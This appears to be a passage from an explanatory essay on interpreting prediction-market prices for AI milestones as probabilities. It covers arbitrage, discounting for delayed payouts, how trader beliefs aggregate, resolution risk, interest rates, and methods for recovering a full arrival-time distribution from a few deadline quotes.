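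Carnegie Mellon University ran a market of this kind on the opening date of its new computer science building. It had 365 outcomes, one for each day of a year, and traders bet on any range by choosing a start and an end date. A market on an AI milestone would also need a "later or never" outcome, whose shares could not pay out until the market's last date had passed.

Somebody has to cover the program's losses, which can reach b times the natural logarithm of the number of outcomes if all prices start equal. For b = 100, that is $139 with four intervals and $590 with 365 days. Because finer intervals raise this limit, Dudík and colleagues propose running several markets side by side, some with broad intervals and others with narrow ones, and reducing b in the finer markets so that the total loss stays bounded. The program itself removes any arbitrage between the markets. For example, if the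 prices for single years in the 2030s add up to more than the price for the whole decade, it adjusts both. Dudík and colleagues tested this design with simulated traders.

*Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (2026) reports that the biggest platforms, Polymarket and Kalshi, match buyers with sellers through order books, and that only some smaller sites set prices by formula. A platform with an order book can still make arbitrage easier by paying traders sooner. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes built a prototype of the missing half of Polymarket's conversion tool, and they describe how Kalshi releases collateral that a trader's combined positions no longer need.

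A similar tool could work for deadline ladders. A 10-year Yes share and a 5-year No share together pay at least one dollar, and two if the milestone arrives between years 5 and 10. A platform could exchange the pair for a dollar and an interval security on those years, so a trader who paid $0.95 for the pair would get the $0.05 profit immediately instead of waiting up to five years.

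## Are arbitrage-free prices probabilities?

The invented ladder of 20, 45 and 65 cents passes every consistency check, but so would a ladder of 1, 2 and 3 cents, which the invented forecaster would think far too cheap. Passing the checks guarantees only that some set of probabilities exists under which each contract's price equals its average payoff. These are called risk-neutral probabilities, and they need not match anyone's beliefs.

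Usually more than one set of probabilities fits, because the prices don't determine how probability is divided within each period. Dalen (2025) notes more generally in *Toward Black-Scholes for Prediction Markets* that markets in yes-or-no contracts are *incomplete*, because traders cannot reproduce the payoff with other trades before the event resolves. Dalen models the log-odds of a price as a random path with occasional jumps, and sets the drift so that the expected change in price is always zero under the risk-neutral probabilities. Traders may well expect the price to rise or fall under their own beliefs.

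### What a dollar is worth after the milestone

The buyer of a Yes share cares how useful a dollar will be if the milestone arrives. Let p be the trader's probability of arrival, v₁ the value of an extra dollar if the milestone arrives and v₀ its value if it doesn't. Leaving the cost of waiting aside, the price at which the trader is willing neither to buy nor to sell is

price = p v₁ / [p v₁ + (1 − p) v₀]

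If a dollar is worth the same whether or not the milestone has arrived, the price equals the probability. For a believed probability of 45%, the price is 0.29 if a dollar is worth half as much once the milestone has arrived, and 0.62 if it is worth twice as much.

For most traders, an election barely changes v₁/v₀. Share prices may move by a few percent, but a dollar buys nearly the same things whoever wins. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, could raise or lower the ratio a lot. Someone who owns shares in AI companies might become twice as rich and have less use for an extra dollar. A programmer who expects to lose half their income would need it more. Even if both gave the milestone a 45% chance, they could trade with each other at any price between 29 and 62 cents, because the programmer would be buying insurance.

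The risk of catastrophe also lowers the price. Suppose a trader puts 45% on the milestone but thinks that in a third of those cases nobody will be alive to spend the money. If a dollar keeps its ordinary value in all other cases, the trader will pay only 35 cents (0.30/0.85).

The odds implied by the price equal the odds the trader believes multiplied by v₁/v₀, so dividing the implied odds by v₁/v₀ recovers the trader's belief. The table shows the results for the invented ladder.

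| Deadline | Price | Belief if a dollar is worth half as much after arrival | Belief if it is worth twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0.20 | 33% | 11% |
| Year 5 | 0.45 | 62% | 29% |
| Year 10 | 0.65 | 79% | 48% |

Both cases fit the same three prices, but if the hazard is constant between deadlines, the median wait is about 3.5 years in one and between 10 and 11 years in the other.

The table assumes the same ratio at every deadline, which is crude. A contract may pay out within days of an announcement, long before AI has changed anyone's income. Even then, a trader who saves the money will care what it buys later. The right ratio also depends on the milestone. A contract on one company's press release probably needs a much smaller correction than a contract on the automation of every job.

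### Waiting for the payout

The last section's trade on an out-of-order ladder returns only about 1% a year if the payout takes five years. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere, and who ignores the small chance of a second dollar, would pay less than 82 cents for the position, which costs 95 cents. The 10-year contract could therefore cost up to 18 cents less than the 5-year contract without giving this trader a reason to act.

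Traders on Polymarket seem reluctant to wait. Only about 3% of the arbitrage profits that Gebele and colleagues identified came from buying a complete set of outcomes to hold until settlement. The rest came through the conversion tool.

Delay also moves prices that contain no arbitrage at all. Polymarket once listed a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, and for months a No share cost about $0.96. This needn't mean that traders saw a 4% chance of the Second Coming, because a buyer of No would earn about 4.2% for locking up the money for most of a year. The example comes from Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, who write the price as

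price = expected payoff × D(τ)

where τ is the time until the winner can collect and D(τ) is a discount that is at most 1. It covers the returns available elsewhere, the inconvenience of locked money and the risk that something goes wrong with the platform.

To estimate D, Gebele and Matthes looked for Polymarket contracts in which one side had cost at least 90 cents for seven days in a row and the price had not later reversed. They took the highest prices at each waiting time, where the remaining doubt about the outcome should be smallest. Three versions of the curve implied average returns of 3.1%, 4.4% and 6.9% a year. The uncorrected prices of near-certain contracts were further below the eventual payoff the longer the contracts had to run. Dividing the prices by D removed 48%, 60% and 88% of this pattern, depending on the version, and slightly more when they estimated the curve on one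 group of events and tested it on another.

Some of the measured discount may still reflect doubt about the outcome. Traders could have had good reasons not to buy at 96 cents, and excluding contracts that later reversed removes the cases where such doubts proved right. There is also little evidence on long waits. Only about 8% of the daily prices in the main test came from contracts with more than 180 days left to run, so applying a 4% discount to a contract on AGI in 2032 is an extrapolation.

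An analyst can't divide every price in a ladder by the discount factor D, because the Yes and No prices must still add up to 1, so waiting cannot lower both. Waiting instead discourages people from trading. If everyone wants 4% a year and treats every payout as coming at the deadline, a trader who gives Yes a probability of p buys Yes only if p × D exceeds its price, and No only if (1 − p) × D exceeds the price of No.

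| Contract | Price of Yes | Buys No with a belief below | Buys Yes with a belief above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-year | 0.20 | 13% | 22% |
| 5-year | 0.45 | 33% | 55% |
| 10-year | 0.65 | 48% | 96% |

Anyone whose probability falls between the last two columns has no reason to trade, so their opinion doesn't affect the price. The Yes thresholds are too high, particularly for the 10-year contract, because Yes pays when the milestone arrives, which may be years before the deadline. Traders can also sell early, but only to someone else willing to wait.

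The same reasoning explains why the price of an unlikely milestone can stay well above zero. Even if everyone were certain that a milestone would not arrive within five years, a Yes share could still cost 18 cents, because buying No at 82 cents would earn only 4% a year. A low price on a distant AI deadline may therefore overstate the probability.

Some platforms now pay traders interest while they wait for a market to resolve. Gebele and Matthes report that Polymarket pays a fixed 4% a year on positions in selected long-dated markets, and that Kalshi pays interest on collateral at a rate it can change. For most waiting times, near-certain contracts on Kalshi trade closer to a dollar than comparable ones on Polymarket. The theory predicts this, but the two platforms also differ in their users, fees and rules.

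Paying interest on only some markets could backfire by making traders demand a better return before they put money into the others. If a trader can hold both Yes and No in an eligible market, the pair is worth a dollar whatever happens and still earns 4%. Gebele and Matthes do not yet see this effect clearly in the data. It is still useful to check whether every contract in an AI ladder earns the same interest, because otherwise part of the difference between two prices may come from the interest.

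### Does the price equal the average belief?

Even if a dollar had the same value in every outcome and contracts paid out immediately, traders would disagree about the probability, and the price would be some combination of their estimates. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) analyzed a simple model in which each trader has a fixed budget unrelated to their beliefs and cares only about expected profit. Each trader therefore spends the whole budget on whichever side they think is underpriced.

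At a price of 0.45, a dollar buys 1/0.45 Yes shares or 1/0.55 No shares. The two sides buy equal numbers of shares only if 45% of the money goes on Yes. A price of 0.45 therefore means that traders with 45% of the money believe the probability is above 45%, which leaves a lot of room for the average:

- The average is lowest if the other 55% of the money belongs to people who think the milestone impossible, and the buyers of Yes are barely above 45%. It is then 0.45 × 0.45, or 20%.
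- The average is highest if the buyers of Yes are certain and everyone else is barely below 45%. It is then 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.45, or 70%.

In general, at a price π the mean belief lies between π² and 2π − π². The range is widest at π = 0.5 and narrows towards 0 and 1. Manski also shows that the price stays the same if traders revise their beliefs towards it, as long as no trader's belief crosses the price.

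*More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, responded to an early draft of the argument by calling it something of a red herring, because supporters of prediction markets had claimed that prices predict events well and had never needed them to equal the mean belief. That is a fair point about elections, where people can check predictions against hundreds of results. But very few contracts on transformative AI have resolved, so readers of AI prices have to rely more on theory.

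Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, gave the theoretical reply. Few people bet everything they have on a small disagreement with the market. If traders instead have *logarithmic utility*, so that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them, a trader with wealth y and belief q buys

y (q − π) / [π(1 − π)]

shares, where a negative number means selling. Purchases and sales cancel when π equals the average belief, weighted by wealth.

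The three invented forecasters from the section on combining forecasts show how much the two models differ. Here they have equal budgets and trade each contract separately.

| Deadline | Beliefs | Price with logarithmic utility | Price under Manski's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 1%, 20%, 60% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Year 5 | 4%, 45%, 85% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Year 10 | 10%, 65%, 95% | 0.57 | 0.65 |

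The gap is at most eight cents here, and unequal wealth matters more. If everyone's beliefs stayed the same but the forecaster who expects fast progress had ten times as much money as each of the others, the 5-year price with logarithmic utility would be 75 cents.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried other assumptions about traders' attitudes to risk and found that the price usually stays close to the mean belief. When beliefs were spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the mean. Bolder traders pull the price towards 50 cents, while more cautious ones push it towards $0 or $1. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also compared prices with about 1.4 million contestants' probabilities for American football games, and the average belief was generally close to the price. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost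 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of people thought he was the likelier winner. Under every combination of assumptions tested, the mean belief that fitted both figures was between 54% and 59%.

The two sides disagree mainly about which assumptions describe real traders, and hardly at all about the mathematics. The final version of Manski's paper reports the result for logarithmic utility, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat his model as the worst case of their own. The football data are evidence against the assumption that traders bet their whole budget.

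The reply applies less well to AI contracts than to football. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through the contract, which rules out the programmer buying insurance. They also warn that their approximation may fail when beliefs are very spread out, especially when they form two clusters, as answers about the automation of occupations did in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Traders may be less divided than survey respondents, but that doesn't justify assuming that the gap is one percentage point.

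### Fees, thin markets and play money

Fees widen the range of beliefs at which a trader has no reason to trade. If the fee for buying a share is two cents, someone who puts 46% on a milestone expects to lose money by buying at 45 cents. Thin trading has a similar effect. When the best bid is 35 cents and the best ask is 55 cents, a website may show the midpoint, 45%, although nobody has offered to trade at that price.

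*Play-money* sites, where users bet with points, avoid some of these problems. Points buy nothing outside the site before or after AGI, so nobody uses them to insure a salary. But a point tied up until 2035 can't be used on next month's questions, so users still have a reason to avoid distant questions, and they have less to gain from correcting a bad price. Evidence from sport suggests that the lack of money does little harm. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a football forecasting contest with almost 2,000 entrants, in which two mock entries that copied prices, one from a real-money market and one from a play-money market, came seventh and ninth. However, those games resolved within days, and an AI ladder gives users much less feedback.

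Comparing play-money and real-money prices on AI is difficult because the contracts rarely cover the same event. At one point in 2025, users of the play-money site Manifold gave AGI a 14% chance of arriving that year, while Polymarket and Kalshi had prices of 27% and 24% for an announcement by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Read as probabilities, these prices imply that the announcement was more likely than AGI itself. We can't tell from the prices alone whether the real-money traders expected OpenAI to use the term loosely for publicity, whether they were more optimistic, or whether waiting costs held up the price of an unlikely event.

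### What exactly will the contract pay for?

A contract pays according to how it is resolved, so its price reflects traders' doubts about the wording and about whoever interprets it. Suppose a trader gives AGI a 50% chance by the deadline, and thinks the contract has an 85% chance of resolving to Yes if AGI arrives and a 5% chance if it doesn't. To this trader, the share is worth 0.50 × 0.85 + 0.50 × 0.05, or 45 cents. The invented 5-year price could come from this trader as easily as from one who puts 45% on AGI and is certain the contract will resolve correctly.

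On Polymarket, anyone can propose how a contract resolved. The proposal becomes final after two hours if nobody disputes it, and a dispute can lead to a vote by holders of a separate crypto token. Even contracts on physical events can be hard to resolve. A contract on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Kostyantynivka by the end of August 2025 depended on whether a particular map showed the town's railway station as captured. Polymarket had to add that the shading must remain after the map's next daily update and that temporary glitches didn't count. A contract on "AGI" has no comparable map to refer to.

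Contracts that depend on a company's announcement are easier to settle, but their outcome also depends on the company's motives. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to consider when to declare it. Traders in announcement contracts therefore have to forecast the company's legal decisions as well as its research progress.

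### Inferring beliefs from trading records

Besides the current price, platforms record price history, trading volume and open orders. Two recent works try to extract more information from these records than the current price gives.

Madrigal-Cianci, Monsalve Maya and Breakey (2026), in *Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems*, use the history of prices and volumes to infer whether the event will happen. They treat each change in the log-odds of the price as coming from one of several hidden types of trader. Informed traders tend to push the price towards the truth, noise traders push it at random, and manipulators push it away from the truth. The mix can change with volume, for instance if informed traders are more active on busy days. The analyst calculates how likely the whole history would be if the event were going to happen and if it weren't, averaging over the unknown details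 of each type, and then applies Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood of the history if Yes / likelihood if No)

The method needs an assumption about which traders are right. A rising price fits equally well with informed buyers betting on a true event and consistently wrong buyers betting on a false one. Madrigal-Cianci and colleagues therefore require that traders of the "informed" type move prices in the right direction.

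The reported experiments use data simulated from the same kind of model that does the inference. When the starting mix was 40% informed traders, 40% noise traders and 20% manipulators, each period added about 0.015 to the log-odds of the right answer, so a hundred periods would multiply the odds by about 4.5. Accuracy fell sharply once the informed share dropped below roughly 15%. For a contract on AI in 2037, the informed share may be close to zero, since the researchers who know most about current systems may know little about systems a decade away. The method also estimates whether the event will happen, rather than what the traders believe.

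Hassoun (2026) tries to estimate beliefs in *Probabilistic Beliefs in Forecasting and Prediction Markets*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York. In a thin market, the waiting orders come mostly from people whose probability estimates are far from the current price. Someone who thinks the probability is 46% has little reason to leave an order when the price is 45 cents, so the order book can have a gap around the current price. Anyone who treated the visible orders as a sample of opinion would wrongly conclude that traders were split into two camps.

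Hassoun corrects for this with a two-part model. One part describes the distribution of beliefs among all traders, and the other describes how likely a given belief is to show up as a visible order. The method simulates order books and searches for a belief distribution that would produce the observed orders and price. The main case study follows Polymarket orders during a May 2025 basketball game between the New York Knicks and the Boston Celtics, where the score gives some idea of what traders should have believed.

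The correction depends on the assumed visibility, because the missing beliefs are not in the data. In an AI ladder, traders with moderate beliefs may stay away because of the waiting cost as well as the thin order book. A visibility model fitted to bets on a game that ends the same evening would miss the effect of the waiting cost. Whichever visibility model is used, the result is a distribution of opinions, and it gives no date for the milestone unless the analyst repeats the exercise at every deadline.

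### Do interest rates reveal expectations about AI?

The bond market is much larger than any prediction market, and its prices also depend on the value of future dollars. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should already be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. Rates were low at the time, so the three concluded that investors did not expect it within about 30 years.

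The argument rests on a standard formula from growth theory:

real interest rate ≈ ρ + θg + m

Here ρ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect to be dead, so lenders demand higher rates in both cases. Interest rates have an advantage over the price of a contract because they rise whether investors expect abundance or catastrophe.

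We can estimate the size of the effect using the invented forecaster's 65% by year 10. With ρ = 1%, θ = 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the real rate without the milestone is about 3%, so a bond that pays one dollar in ten years costs $0.74. If the milestone's arrival by then would double consumption and so halve the value of that dollar, the bond is worth 0.74 × (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.5), or $0.50, and yields about 7% a year. With a 10% chance of the milestone, the yield would be only 3.6%, and an investor could easily miss the small rise from 3% among the other influences on interest rates.

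The most obvious difficulty is that government borrowing, central banks, ageing populations and the demand for safe assets also move real rates. Heavy borrowing to build data centers could raise them even if AGI were far away. A low rate is therefore weak evidence against short timelines, and a rise would be weak evidence for them.

Another objection is that the formula treats everybody as one average person. If most of the gains from AI go to a small group of shareholders, other people may expect to lose their wages and so save more, which would push interest rates down. Defenders can answer that wealthy investors hold most bonds and would share in the gains, but whether rates would rise or fall is still less certain than the formula suggests.

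The argument also depends on investors correcting the market when it is wrong. An investor who expects explosive growth can sell long-term bonds short, but may have to wait years for rates to rise, and shares in AI companies look like a more direct bet. An investor who expects extinction can benefit only by borrowing money and spending it beforehand. A small group with good information about AI could be right and still have no visible effect on a market this large. Low rates would then show that most bond investors do not expect transformative AI, but better-informed people might still expect it.

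Bonds with different maturities give something like a ladder, because an expected jump in growth in the 2030s should raise long-term yields more than short-term ones. But each yield depends on both the probability of the milestone and the size of its effect. In the example, a 65% chance that consumption doubles gives the same yield as a 36% chance that it rises tenfold.

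## Can a distribution be recovered without assuming its shape?

Even if an analyst treats prices as probabilities, they give probabilities only at the quoted deadlines. The analyst can fill the gaps with a standard family such as the Weibull, which fixes the shape of the curve in advance. Researchers who study option and election markets often instead consider every distribution that fits the quotes and choose one by a stated criterion, such as smoothness.

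To see why they need a preference, divide the 30 years after 1 January 2027 into 120 quarters, and add one cell for the never mass, which here means arrival after those 30 years or not at all. A forecast is then a list of 121 probabilities. The three invented quotes, and the rule that everything sums to 1, give four equations:

p₁ + … + p₈ = 0.20

p₉ + … + p₂₀ = 0.25

p₂₁ + … + p₄₀ = 0.20

p₄₁ + … + p₁₂₁ = 0.35

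Four equations can't determine 121 unknowns. The probability of arrival by year 7, for example, can be anything from 45% to 65%. Without the standard families, we therefore need some other assumption to choose a single distribution.

### The indifferent trader

Berg, Geweke and Rietz (2010), in *Memoirs of an indifferent trader*, worked out such a preference for US presidential elections using prices from the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade small amounts of real money. A vote-share contract pays $1 times the candidate's share of the vote, so John Kerry's contract paid $0.488 in 2004. A winner-takes-all contract pays $1 if the candidate gets the most votes. In some years people could also trade contracts on ranges of vote share, such as 50% to 52%.

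The method uses a hypothetical trader who cares only about average payoffs, pays no trading costs and has no reason to change any portfolio they are given. If the vote-share contract has a bid of 0.49 and an ask of 0.50, this trader must expect a share between 49% and 50%, because otherwise they would buy or sell. Similarly, the bid and ask of the winner-takes-all contract limit the probability the trader can assign to a share above one half. Berg and colleagues do not claim that such a trader exists, or that the result describes what real traders believe. Manski's objection about average beliefs therefore does not affect the calculation, though it still matters to anyone who uses the result as a forecast.

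The unknowns are the probabilities of 100 possible vote shares, from 0.5% to 99.5% in steps of one percentage point. They cannot be negative and must sum to 1. Each contract adds two inequalities, such as

bid ≤ a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a₁₀₀p₁₀₀ ≤ ask

for the vote-share contract, where aᵢ is the share at point i. Many distributions usually satisfy all the inequalities, so Berg and colleagues rank them with a *prior*, a statement of which distributions are more plausible before anyone looks at the prices. Their prior favours smooth and concentrated distributions. In simplified form, it penalises

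- bends in the curve: Σ (pᵢ − 2pᵢ₊₁ + pᵢ₊₂)²
- probability far from the mean: Σ e^(20|aᵢ − v|) pᵢ

where v is the midpoint of the vote-share prices. The first sum is zero if the probabilities lie on a straight line. The number 20 sets how fast the second penalty grows with distance, and Berg and colleagues chose it after trying several values.

The best distribution has the lowest total penalty among those that satisfy the inequalities. Because the penalty is quadratic and the inequalities are linear, finding it is a *quadratic programming* problem, which standard software solves quickly. The hardest case took 0.4 seconds, and Berg and colleagues updated the distribution every minute during the 2008 campaign.

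Berg and colleagues applied the method to 399 days before the elections of 1992, 1996, 2000 and 2004. On each day they had between 4 and 12 inequalities for the 100 unknowns, so the prior had a lot of influence. The prior alone gives a standard deviation about half that of past vote shares, and the estimates for 2000 and 2004 were often close to this minimum. They conclude that the prices were informative, because the estimated distributions were much narrower than the historical one. But the prior would have produced a narrow distribution anyway, which weakens that conclusion.

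### Days that ruled out the usual curves

The case against standard families is stronger. The usual family for a fraction between 0 and 1 is the *beta distribution*. If its mean is above 50%, the probability of winning must be higher than that mean. But on 17 August 2004, the midpoint prices implied an expected Democratic share of 51.5% and only a 49.5% chance of winning. Midpoint prices were inconsistent with a beta distribution on 59 of the 399 days. The logistic normal, another common choice for vote shares, fails on the same days.

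Small errors in the midpoints could explain some of these cases. On 23 days, however, the expected share and the chance of winning were on opposite sides of 50% for every price between the bids and asks, which no beta, logistic normal or symmetric distribution can fit.

Distributions that fit such prices sometimes have two peaks. On 2 October 2000, the prices implied an expected Democratic vote share of at most 49.0% but a chance of winning of at least 60.2%. The method reconciled them with a large peak just above 50% and a second peak well below it, which pulled the average down. The next day the upper limit on the expected share rose to 51.2%, and the second peak disappeared. Berg and colleagues attribute most of the extra peaks to conflicts between the prices of different contracts, so the second peak is not good evidence that traders feared a heavy defeat for one day. If a curve for an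 AI milestone has one peak in 2029 and another in 2040, an out-of-date price may also be the cause, and the analyst should rule that out before describing a fast and a slow scenario.

The method returns only the most probable distribution, so an analyst can't tell how many others are almost as probable. Berg and colleagues note that the analyst could instead sample from the *posterior*, the prior restricted to distributions that satisfy the inequalities. A computer would draw thousands of these distributions, choosing more plausible ones more often. For the invented quotes, each draw would give a probability of arrival by year 7, and the analyst could report the range that contains 90% of these probabilities.

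Sampling was too slow for updates every minute, but that hardly matters for AI forecasts that people revise every few months. The range would still depend on the prior, because a prior that favors smoothness more strongly gives a narrower range from the same quotes.

### Smoothing the invented quotes

Berg and colleagues studied vote shares, so the following adaptation to dates is only an illustration. It uses the 121 cells from the start of this section. The three quotes are single numbers, so they become equalities, although a ladder with bids and asks would give inequalities as before. The smoothness penalty covers the 120 quarters but not the never cell, which has no neighbours in time. For now, the illustration omits the penalty on distance from the mean.

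| Time after 1 January 2027 | Probability per quarter |
|---|---|
| Start | 2.6% |
| Year 2 | 2.4% |
| Year 5 | 1.7% |
| Year 10 | 0.4% |
| Year 17.3 onwards | 0% |

The smoothest curve has a median of 5.8 years, in line with the fitted families, but its tail is much less believable. It puts 3% on the years between 10 and 17.3, nothing on the years from 17.3 to 30, and 32% on the never cell. The forecaster gave no quote for any date after 2037, yet the curve implies that a milestone still missing in spring 2044 is certain not to arrive before 2057. The tail has this shape because the probabilities are already falling quickly at year 10, and a curve bends less if it continues down to zero than if it levels off. The never cell carries no penalty, so the leftover probability can go there.

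Adding the penalty on distance from the mean would not help. It suits vote shares, because a major-party candidate rarely gets less than 35% or more than 65%, and surprises are about as likely in either direction. With the value of 20, probability placed 6 points from the mean is penalized 3.3 times as heavily as probability at the mean, and probability placed 30 points away about 400 times as heavily.

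Dates are different, because a wait can exceed the mean by decades. If the 30 years are rescaled to a length of 1 and the centre is at year 6, the penalty is 55 times higher at year 12 than at the centre, and about 163,000 times higher at year 24. Long but plausible waits therefore get almost no probability. The centre is also hard to choose, because no contract in the ladder pays in proportion to the waiting time, and the mean is infinite if there is any chance of "never". The "never" cell also has no defined distance from the mean, so the analyst would have to invent a penalty for it, which would largely determine the probability of "never".

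A better penalty would compare the curve with a reference distribution that already has a reasonable tail, or smooth the logarithm of the probabilities instead of the probabilities themselves. Researchers who study stock options have developed versions of both.

### Maximum entropy

The *entropy* of a list of probabilities is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is largest when they are all equal. The maximum-entropy method chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that match the data, on the grounds that this adds the least information. *Maximum Entropy Distributions Inferred from Option Portfolios on an Asset* (Neri and Schneider, 2009) applies the method to call options and to digital options, which pay a fixed amount if a stock ends above a threshold. A digital option corresponds to a contract with a deadline.

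The digital prices determine how much probability lies between neighbouring thresholds. When call prices are available too, they determine the average stock price within each interval. The maximum-entropy density inside an interval then has the form

g(x) = α e^(βx)

where α sets the total probability and β tilts the curve until the average is right. Each interval can be solved separately.

A deadline ladder has no counterpart to the call prices, so β is zero and the density is flat within each period. For the invented quotes, the density is 10% a year until year 2, 8.3% a year from then until year 5, and 4% a year from then until year 10, which puts the median at 6.25 years. If the forecaster added that an arrival between years 2 and 5 would come at year 3.2 on average, instead of the 3.5 implied by a flat density, β for that period would be −0.41 and the density would be 3.4 times as high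 at the start of the period as at the end.

The flat density jumps at every deadline, and a forecaster's beliefs are unlikely to do the same. Option analysts can avoid the jumps when they have only call prices, because the digital prices can then vary within limits. In *A Family of Maximum Entropy Densities Matching Call Option Prices* (2011), Neri and Schneider show that exactly one density in the resulting family is continuous, and that it also has the highest entropy. The jumps remain in a ladder because the probabilities at the deadlines, which correspond to digital prices, are already fixed by the data.

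The tail is again the larger problem. No distribution has the highest entropy on an unlimited range, because spreading the probability further always increases entropy. With a limit of 30 years, the method spreads the last 35% evenly over the remaining 80 quarters and the never cell, which gets only 0.4%. Extending the limit to 60 years would cut that to 0.2%. The smoothest curve gave the same cell 32%, and both forecasts match every quote. The method is neutral only about the cells the analyst chose, and the quotes give no reason to treat "never" as equivalent to one quarter.

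It would help to also ask the forecaster for the average arrival date beyond the last threshold. Neri and Schneider show that if this average is known, the tail becomes exponential. Suppose the forecaster says that a milestone that arrives after 2037 will take another 12 years on average. The tail for those arrivals then has a constant hazard rate of 1/12, or about 8% a year. The forecaster has to state separately the probability that the milestone never arrives.

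If nobody can ask the forecaster, the analyst can minimise *relative entropy*, which measures how far a distribution is from a chosen reference distribution q:

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

For a ladder, the solution is to keep the reference distribution's proportions within each period between deadlines and rescale them to match the quotes. Two references show the effect. Both have a constant hazard rate of 0.10 a year among arrivals, but one assigns zero probability to "never" and the other assigns 15%.

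| Preference | Median wait | Years 10 to 30 | After year 30 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothest probabilities | 5.8 years | 3.0% | 32.0% |
| Maximum entropy, 121 cells | 6.25 years | 34.6% | 0.4% |
| Closest to a constant hazard | 6.0 years | 30.3% | 4.7% |
| Closest to a constant hazard with 15% "never" | 6.0 years | 20.5% | 14.5% |

Changing the reference in the last two rows changes only the tail, the probabilities after year 10. Relative entropy requires an assumption about the tail, as the other methods do, but the analyst must state it explicitly, which lets readers disagree with it.

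### Smoothing the logarithm

Frasso and Eilers (2018), in *Direct semi-parametric estimation of the state price density implied in option prices*, smooth the logarithm of the density. They minimise

Σ (observed price − fitted price)² + λ Σ (differences between neighbouring log probabilities)²

where λ sets the weight on smoothness. The differences can be of a higher order, such as changes in the slope of the log probabilities. A probability calculated from its logarithm is always positive, so the method needs no separate rule against negative values.

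For dates, the logarithm allows a long tail. A fall from 2% to 1% counts the same as a fall from 0.02% to 0.01%, so the curve can shrink gradually over decades without having to reach zero. Frasso and Eilers choose λ from the data, for instance with the Akaike criterion. Three quotes contain far too little information for that, so the analyst would have to choose λ by judgment.

Heavy smoothing also produces the standard families. A penalty on changes in the slope of the log probabilities is zero when they fall in a straight line, which gives an exponential curve with a constant hazard. Frasso and Eilers penalise differences of one order higher, which are zero for a normal curve. On a scale of log waiting time, that penalty would favour a lognormal. The analyst therefore still chooses between the same tails as before by choosing a penalty, although the quotes can pull the curve away from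 the favoured family where there are enough of them.

### Mixtures with many components

*State Price Density Estimation via Nonparametric Mixtures* (Yuan, 2009) models the density as a mixture of lognormals without limiting their number in advance. The method chooses the mixture that minimizes the squared distance between its option prices and the observed ones. Yuan proves that with n prices there is always a best fit with at most n + 1 components, all with the smallest width the analyst allows, so the search can ignore larger mixtures. Yuan chooses this minimum width by leaving out one price at a time and checking how well the others predict it.

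Across 5,000 simulations, each with 25 noisy option prices, the average estimate was close to the true density. For real options on the S&P 500 share index in December 2002, a single lognormal underpriced some contracts by as much as 25%, while the mixture fitted well. Yuan also shows that as the number of prices grows, the squared error of the estimated density shrinks almost as fast as it would if the analyst knew the right family of distributions. This guarantee holds only where there are enough strike prices, so it doesn't cover a tail beyond the last strike.

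A mixture has too much freedom when there are only three quotes to fit. If the components are narrow, humps at 1, 3.2, 7 and 15 years with weights of 20%, 25%, 20% and 35% fit the invented forecaster's quotes almost perfectly, and the fit is just as good if the last hump moves to year 100. Choosing the width by leaving out one quote would mean predicting that quote from the other two. A mixture makes more sense for a ladder with many deadlines, such as the one on a strike against Iran, which had 63. Dirichlet process mixtures add a prior over the components, so they can rank mixtures that fit equally well.

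### Inflation forecasts from Kalshi prices

When there are many contracts, a simple histogram may be enough. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) uses Kalshi contracts that pay if monthly US inflation exceeds a threshold such as 0.2%, 0.3% or 0.4%. Subtracting the prices of neighbouring contracts gives the probability of each range, as in a deadline ladder. A typical distribution has only four or five ranges. The sample has 522 of these distributions, taken between 30 days and one hour before 46 releases of headline inflation and 39 of core inflation, which excludes food and energy.

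When prices are out of order, Angelini sets any negative probability to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. This is cruder than isotonic regression because it can change prices that were already in order. For example, the inconsistent ladder of 0.20, 0.45 and 0.40 gives raw masses of 20%, 25%, −5% and 60%. Removing the negative mass and rescaling lowers the 2-year probability from 20% to 19%, whereas isotonic regression would leave it at 20%.

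Angelini calculates a mean by giving each range a representative value, which for an open-ended range is based on the width of the range next to it. A similar rule would place the invented forecaster's last 35% at about year 12.5, giving a mean wait of 7 years. The rule is tolerable for inflation, where the open-ended ranges usually hold little probability, but here it would reduce the most uncertain third of the forecast to a single number.

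The Kalshi means predicted headline inflation with a typical error (root mean square) of 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.27 for a six-month average of past inflation and 0.33 for the previous month's figure. For core inflation, they were no better than the averages. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) also find that Kalshi's forecasts were more accurate for headline inflation than the consensus of economists surveyed by Bloomberg, and about equally accurate for core inflation and unemployment.

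Angelini's main result is that the Kalshi probability of high inflation was higher after inflation had exceeded forecasts, while the gap between the Kalshi mean and economists' consensus barely changed. When inflation had come in 0.1 percentage points above economists' median forecast the month before, the probability of inflation above 0.3% was about 4.7 points higher, after controlling for the current consensus. Other ways of dividing the probability within each range gave increases of 3.9 to 5.7 points, so the result doesn't depend on one particular rule. The statistical evidence is moderate, and slightly weaker under a test designed for small samples.

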